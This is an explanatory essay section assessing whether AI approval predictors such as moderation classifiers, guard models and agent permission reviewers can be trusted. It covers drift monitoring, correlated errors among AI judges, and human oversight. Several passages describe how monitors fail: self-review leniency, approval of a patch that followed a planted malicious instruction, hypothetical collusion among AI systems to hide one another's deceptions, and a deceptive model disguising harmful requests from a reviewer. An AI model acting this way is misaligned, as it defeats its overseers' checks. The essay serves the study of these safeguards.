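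### Monitoring scores instead of labels

A developer without labels can watch for changes in the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares recent scores with an earlier reference set. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of inputs in each set that scored at or below it, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a limit. For example, if 95% of the reference inputs scored at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest 100 did, the largest difference is at least 35 percentage points.

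The test covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to one of five kinds of new input. The table gives the average number of new inputs before the alarm went off.

| Classifier | Rephrased harmful prompts | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Text optimised to fool a classifier |
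|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The optimised text was the slowest to detect with DeBERTa but the fastest with Llama Guard, so a developer can't assume that a monitor tuned for one classifier will suit another. In 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the switch and a parallel stream of harmless prompts triggered no alarm. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes.

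These delays are close to a best case, because every input after the switch was new. In a simulation with DeBERTa, new inputs had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. Methods that add up small deviations over a longer period could detect a 4% share after about 930 inputs, but serious attacks are normally far rarer than that, and tests of these methods' false-alarm rate on mixed traffic gave conflicting results.

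The monitor also responds to change, whether or not it is harmful. The software truncated the long texts, leaving only harmless material in two-thirds of them, but they still set off alarms. In a separate test, Leong used 22 prompts chosen because DeBERTa had wrongly rated them safe. DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of their scores resembled those of harmless prompts. A monitor that relies on a classifier's scores can't be expected to detect attacks that the classifier confidently rates as safe.

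Ordinary variety in harmless prompts also causes false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit using a representative sample of the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. That sample has to be free of the attacks the monitor is supposed to detect, or the monitor will treat them as normal.

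### Conformal adaptation

After an alarm, the developer still needs to know which verdicts to trust. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding whether a classifier should give a verdict or refer the case to a person, so it is one way to put Drexler's claim 5 into practice.

The developer starts with labelled examples and calculates an error score for each, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With 19 examples and a 90% target, the formula sets the limit at the 18th-lowest score, say 0.7. For each new input, the system keeps every label whose error score would be 0.7 or less. It acts if exactly one label remains and otherwise asks a person.

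If the new inputs resemble the labelled ones, the correct label will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. When traffic changes, the developer can give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. For example, if the two examples with the highest error scores are of a kind that has become five times as common, each now counts as five examples, which raises the limit to 0.95.

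| Estimated probability of harm | Error score for "harmful" | Error score for "safe" | Limit 0.7 | Limit 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Block | Block |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Block | Ask a person |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Allow | Ask a person |

To calculate the weights, Leong trained a second model to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated old and new inputs perfectly. It rated every labelled example as completely unlike the new traffic, so all of them got the same minimum weight and the limit barely changed. A common check on such weights, the effective sample size, did not reveal the failure. It is highest when all weights are equal, so it was at or near its maximum, which is normally a good sign.

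With public jailbreaks, Llama Guard's system kept the correct label for 54% of inputs, down from 89%, and the correction raised this to only about 56%. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before calculating the weights raised it to 88.5%. The same compression worked for ShieldGemma, but Leong tested its effect on accuracy only for public jailbreaks. The labelled examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a much more extreme change than ordinary drift.

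These percentages count "ask a person" as a success whenever both labels remain, so a system that referred every case to a person would score 100%. Leong did not measure how many cases would go to people, so the study can't show whether the method meets Drexler's condition that it not ask too often.

### Repair without retraining the classifier

Sandoval and Topcu built a correction model to match a classifier to a deployer's policy, and the model can also detect and repair drift. An alarm goes off when the number of verdicts it marks as probably wrong rises.

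They tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten harm categories left out of the correction model's training. In each run, they added one category to recorded traffic and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected the new category in all 100 runs, ten per category, typically when the category reached 11.5% of traffic. About 420 items from the category would have arrived by then. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without drift. A simple monitor of Llama Guard's scores detected the new category in the same 100 runs, slightly later but with no false alarms, so the method's main advantage is the repair.

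After an alarm, the system gets correct labels for 300 recent items, updates the correction model and tests it on another 300. The update passes if the rate of caught violations is at most five percentage points lower than before the drift and the rate of false refusals is at most five points higher. If it fails, the system can get more labels and try again, up to four attempts in all.

This worked in 79 of 100 cases without retraining Llama Guard, and 64 of those needed only one attempt. It took a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. With as many labels as the data could supply, up to 3,720, 87 repairs succeeded.

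The update caught more violations than the old version in only 44 of the 79 cases, so "repair" overstates what some of the updates did. The median gain across all 79 was 1.4 points. In many of the other 35 cases, the old version had probably not lost enough accuracy to fail the test in the first place. A 300-item test is also imprecise, with a standard error of three to seven points for the share of violations caught.

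Repeated repairs exposed another weakness, because after each one the monitor treated traffic that included the new category as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of successive categories, and two ended because a later category set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no new labelling, so there was no way to know how much harm had got through.

### When the service itself changes

Few public records show how production classifiers change. Companies announce new versions and closures, but the best measurement comes from outsiders who ran old text through a newer version of Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier.

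In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell by almost half, from 21,744 to 11,676. The new version may have wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts, missed more toxic ones, or both. Determining which would require human labels, which the comparison did not include.

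The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the results changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The researchers found no announcement that explained the size of the changes. Jigsaw had an announcement group but told users it could not notify them of every update.

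Such checks will become impossible when Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to look up those scores but not score new text. The group has also asked Jigsaw to release the underlying models.

OpenAI gives developers more warning. Its *Moderation* guide says the company plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gave six months' notice before it shut down the older text-moderation models on 27 October 2025. The replacement was a different classifier with differently calibrated scores, as OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explains. If the old model gave a borderline comment 0.1 and the new one gives it 0.5, a threshold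 of 0.3 now blocks a comment it used to allow.

One developer, adharbertwork, seems to have had this problem. In the forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, they reported that flags rose from about 10 a day to about 1,000 after they switched models, even with higher thresholds. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include a check of which flags were right.

AI judges can change in the same way, because many of them are general-purpose models with grading instructions. GPT-5-Nano, whose labels Sandoval and Topcu's study treated as correct, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after that version's date. OpenAI recommends a replacement but doesn't report how often the two models agree. A developer who wanted to know would have to run both on the same answers before the old one shuts down.

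### Does experience at scale keep them current?

The best evidence for Drexler's claim 6 comes from Piet and colleagues, who retrained a detector every week on new prompts from its own traffic, using its own verdicts as labels. This reduced misses from 4% to 0.3%, with the false refusal rate held at 0.1%. It worked as well as retraining on human labels for every prompt, even though people had labelled only the first month's data.

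Self-training works when new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the detector to catch most of them. If it misses a new type, it labels those prompts harmless and is then retrained on the wrong labels. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other questions known to be harmful. It missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) but caught some new types that the first had missed. Its false alarms make it unsuitable for automatic retraining, so they suggest using it to find cases for human analysts. They also assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector, which is unlikely to be true for a well-known service.

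A classifier can't learn about a policy change from more traffic. After Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology rules, for example, training the classifier on its own old verdicts would have preserved the old policy.

A repair may need little labelling. At one minute per item, the median repair in Sandoval and Topcu's study would take a person ten hours. Knowing when a repair is needed is harder, because the monitors work best when the new traffic is common and the classifier already scores it as suspicious. Developers therefore also need to label samples of both allowed and blocked cases, on a regular schedule and after every change of model.

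Drexler expected scale to spread the cost of correcting errors over many users, and a provider could spread it this way for any policy its customers share. But a hospital with its own rules about toxic doses would have to recheck the classifier against those rules whenever the provider changed the model.

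## Are these components really separate and bounded?

The case for approval predictors rests partly on their accuracy, but Drexler also expects them to be safe because of how they fit into a larger system. Developers can test a predictor by itself if it is separate from the planner whose work it checks, performs one bounded task, and has no goals that would give it a reason to deceive them. Today's components have these properties to different degrees.

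| Component | Separate from the model it judges? | Bounded? | No goals beyond its task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | Yes, it has its own weights | Yes, content in and scores out | Yes |
| Guard model | Usually has its own weights | Yes, a conversation in and a label out | Yes |
| Linear probe | No, it reads the guarded model's activations | Yes, activations in and one number out | Yes |
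| Auto mode's classifier | A separate call to a model from the same company | Mostly, but it also gives reasons | Yes, in this role |
| Auto-review | A separate call to a model from the same company | Partly, because it chooses what to inspect | Yes, in this role |
| AI judge used in training | Often from the same family | Yes, an answer in and a score out | Yes, but its scores shape another model's habits |

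It is easy to verify that components have separate weights, but this helps only if they also make different mistakes. Anthropic's weapons classifiers learned from examples that Claude wrote, so they may share some of Claude's misconceptions. The linear probe is the least separate component in the table, but it agreed less closely with a text classifier than two text classifiers did with each other.

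### What a judge shares with the model it judges

Reviewer and actor are least separate when a model reviews its own action in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote a code patch and then rated whether it was correct. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, as text from the user, the model rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same answer. In a security test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted malicious instruction.

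The bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. A separate call to the same model should therefore avoid most of it. The bias was also much weaker for actions by other models, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions may overestimate how well it will judge its own actions.

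Another advantage of a separate call is that Auto-review only has to decide whether the action should run. Trębacz and colleagues point out that OpenAI optimises the coding agent itself to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval rule as another obstacle.

But a separate call doesn't remove preferences that come from the model's training. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers got more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges. The gap ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, whose answers got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the others.

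It would have been misleading to make the more obvious comparison between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families. That comparison made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. Familiarity may account for much of the real effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

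*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that AI judges prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, choosing a judge from another company won't remove the bias.

### How often do they make the same mistake?

For a permission classifier, errors it shares with the agent are a bigger problem than a bias toward familiar prose. If the agent mistakes a server for a test machine, a classifier that makes the same mistake will let the agent delete the data.

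*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Some overlap is natural because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

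This distorts grading, because a judge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores than their accuracy could explain. The paper also reports that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

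Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on panels of judges, which had to say which of two answers was better. They express a panel's worth as the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, *ρ* was 0.56, so three judges from three companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only about 0.07.

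The same figures give a rough idea of how well one model can check another. Suppose a planner is wrong in a share *p* of cases and a checker in a share *q*. Then

P(both wrong) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The three frontier judges were wrong about 8% of the time and the small open models about 34%. In the table, a frontier judge counts as the planner and another judge as the checker.

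| Checker | Both wrong | Planner's mistakes caught | Planner's correct decisions disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, if errors were independent | 0.6% | 92% | 8% |
| Frontier model, with the measured correlation | 4.8% | 40% | 4% |
| Small open model, with the measured correlation | 3.6% | 55% | 33% |

With the measured correlation, two frontier models are wrong together more than seven times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The small model catches more of the planner's mistakes even though it makes four times as many of its own. But it also disputes a third of the planner's correct decisions, so nobody could use it as a veto. These judges compared answers rather than approving actions, so the table doesn't estimate any product's miss rate.

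Training a model specifically to judge may not make its errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the mistakes of two models built for judging largely overlap with those of general language models. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the labels, because the human raters sometimes disagreed.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares how well OpenAI's code reviewer handles code written by people and by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. On human code, 53% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 46% on Codex's code. The reviewer also found a larger share of known bugs in human code. The researchers consider it similarly effective on both, and the gap in the first measure is small. However, an earlier AI reviewer had found the known bugs and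 people had confirmed them, so the test would not include mistakes that both generations of the reviewer overlook.

### Shared mistakes need no collusion

Drexler considered a different way for several checks to fail together, in which advanced AI systems could cooperate to deceive their users and hide one another's deceptions. In Section 20 of the 2019 report, he argues that such collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly, can observe one another, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part.

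Developers can reverse all of these conditions. They can use many systems with different training, information and roles, including critics that look for faults. They can also have each system make a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones. One critic that reports the deception can then be enough to end it.

Collusion can end when one system defects and reveals it, but a shared mistake can't end this way because a system with the same blind spot as the others has nothing to report. Khullar and colleagues make a related point that the leniency they measured probably has different causes from deliberate collusion but a similar result, because the monitor still judges its own actions leniently.

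Of Drexler's remedies, diversity is the most useful against shared mistakes. Drexler calls it essential for independent checks (section 12) and easy to provide (section 20). The main coding products make little use of it, since Claude judges Claude's actions in auto mode and a GPT model judges Codex's in Auto-review. Using a rival company's frontier model as the judge would probably provide less independence than one might expect.

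One agent and one classifier from the same company also meet two conditions that Drexler thinks favour collusion, small numbers and similarity. The studies of correlated errors did not test for deliberate cooperation. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

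### A broad model with a narrow task

The general models behind auto mode and Auto-review have learned far more than judging a shell command requires. In Section 21 of his report, Drexler argues that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task. His example is again translation, a function from one string of text to another. The training data and objective defined the task, so nobody had to define it formally to keep it within bounds.

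By the same reasoning, a permission classifier is a function

(user's messages, agent's actions) → {allow, block},

however much the model inside it has learned. The first stage of auto mode's classifier fits this well, since it returns a single yes-or-no token. Over 25 reviewed actions, it can pass on at most 25 bits of information. It can't use them to edit a file or propose a plan of its own.

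The comparison with translation is imperfect, because a translation system gets its task from training, but a general model in this role gets it from a prompt. With a different prompt, the same weights could plan a project or write the commands the model now checks. The boundary therefore depends on the surrounding software, which chooses the inputs and accepts only a yes or no. Developers can inspect that software without understanding the model, which is much of what Drexler wanted. But even with the output limited to a yes or no, one mistaken "allow" can let through a command that deletes a database.

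A component is less separate from the agent when it explains its decisions. *OSGuard's* guardrail, auto mode and Auto-review all give the agent a reason when they block an action, and the agent uses that reason to revise its plan. This makes blocks much less disruptive, but a bad explanation could steer the agent towards a worse action. The reviewer may be able to block that action too, unless it repeats its mistake.

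Tools loosen the boundary further, but they can also make a component more accurate. OpenAI's code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code than when it saw only the proposed changes. That supports Alexander's suggestion that good thinking may require a system to choose what to look at next. The reviewer still has one task, but its inputs are no longer fixed, and running code can have side effects. Limiting checks to read-only ones, as Auto-review does, is a sensible compromise.

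Drexler recommends fixed systems that treat each case as new. A judge that kept notes between cases might learn which servers belong to a user and stop blocking harmless commands. But it might also carry a planted instruction or a mistaken approval into later cases, and a developer who tested it on one decision at a time would not find the problem.

### Do tools turn into agents?

A classifier that can only veto an agent's actions doesn't set goals. It can remove some of the actions the agent proposes, but it can't add one. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that similarly limited "tool AIs", which only supply information or predictions and let people decide what to do with them, will lose out to systems that act.

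Gwern's economic reason is that people are slow. If human review takes half of a process's time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The technical reason is that a system usually predicts better if it can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what to try next. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so in principle it should perform at least as well as a tool.

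The economic pressure is clear in coding products. Trębacz and colleagues complain that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission, and report that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work autonomously for longer. In both cases, the component that replaced the person is still a filter, but it lets the agent act with much less human supervision.

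The technical argument explains why code reviewers now have tools. But choosing which file to read is very different from pursuing goals in the world, and a developer can allow the first without the second.

Drexler's main answer is that people want services, and a collection of services can provide whatever a single general agent could. Drexler also argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task discourages anything outside it, because off-task planning wastes resources. Anthropic's weapons safeguards fit this prediction. To cut their cost, the company replaced a first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which can do very little except its task. Cost therefore favours simpler components when there are many cases to check, but using tools can be better for accuracy when the cases are few and difficult.

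Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a more formal defence of prediction without agency. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence events. In their design, the predictor estimates the risk of harm and ordinary code outside it applies the threshold. The code withholds an output if

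logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) > α,

where logit converts a probability *p* into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and α is the limit. If releasing an answer would raise the estimated risk from 1% to 5%, for example, the left side is about 1.65. An earlier proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would also raise a warning if harm were plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. That would presumably cause many more false refusals.

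The design depends on training that never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would directly favour that pattern. The proof doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. The design also needs a way to label most of its training text as people's claims rather than as facts. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this labelling but no finished method.

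Today's AI judges don't meet this standard. Many are general models whose training rewarded answers that people liked, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a source of hidden goals. A small classifier trained once on fixed labels comes much closer. But their requirement also forbids using deployment results to select later predictors, a practice roughly like the one Drexler recommends in claim 6. A developer may have to choose between this strict guarantee and a predictor that learns from its use.

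Claim 2 is that an approval predictor need not carry the risks of an agent. One clear example, such as a small moderation classifier or a probe, is enough to show this. The claim also holds for a general model that answers yes or no, as long as the software restricts it to that role. But the claim covers only the predictor's own risks, and a safe predictor can still approve a dangerous action by the agent.

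### Where does human attention go?

Section 24 of Drexler's report distinguishes three ways people can be involved in an automated process: participating in it, guiding it by setting its objectives, or monitoring it and intervening. Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow basic AI research, but cautions that applications that affect the world present different risks.

Approval components reduce participation, but people still have several jobs:

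- **Writing policies.** Anthropic wrote the rules for Fable 5's classifiers. In auto mode, companies and users can add their own.
- **Setting thresholds.** Anthropic chose how wide a safety margin to give Fable 5. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation scores can set their own limits.
- **Labelling hard cases.** Annotators and experts do this, usually for the company that trains the classifier.
- **Hearing appeals.** Few people seem to do this.
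- **Deciding escalations.** This is the main job left to the users of coding agents, after repeated blocks or when the agent can't find a safer route.

Apart from the last, most of these jobs belong to the provider or to a company that builds on its model. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review leaves the agent's limits as they were and changes only who reviews requests to go beyond them. The change to the software is small, but it gives OpenAI's model the authority to make a decision that used to be the user's.

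Centralising decisions lets a provider pay experts to spend weeks on a rule that no user would spend an hour on. It also lets the provider change a rule for everyone at once, as Anthropic's August revision did when it removed most of Fable 5's biology fallbacks. But a bad rule also affects everyone at once, whereas users who approve their own agents' actions make at least partly different mistakes.

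Switching providers may not help someone whom a classifier wrongly refuses. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the difference isn't all due to shared mistakes. Classifiers from different AI providers could similarly all block the same harmless question.

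### Can the system tell when to ask?

One way to measure the uncertainty that claim 5 relies on is to consult two models and ask a person when they disagree, but shared mistakes make this much less useful. In the earlier calculation, a person checking disagreements between two frontier models would have to decide only 6.5% of cases but would see only 40% of the planner's mistakes. With the small open model as the checker, the person would see 55% of the mistakes but would have to decide 35% of cases.

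The products described here mostly avoid the problem because they don't use uncertainty to decide when to ask the user. Auto mode counts blocks, and Anthropic's weapons safeguards send suspicious exchanges to a more capable classifier instead of a person. The safeguards follow the logic of claim 5 fairly closely and show that a less capable model can pick out cases that need closer review. But the reviewer is another model with much the same background, so its review is less independent than the human advice Drexler had in mind.

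Human advice may also become less useful as people give it less often. Gwern warns that people who oversee automated systems lose the skill to correct them, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation. Someone who decides three cases in 10,000, as in OpenAI's example of Auto-review, won't suffer much approval fatigue, but may not have followed the agent's work closely enough to judge them. The architecture therefore only partly supports claim 5. Current systems can identify many doubtful cases, but they miss those in which the models share a confident mistake, and the person who has to decide the cases they do identify may be poorly prepared.
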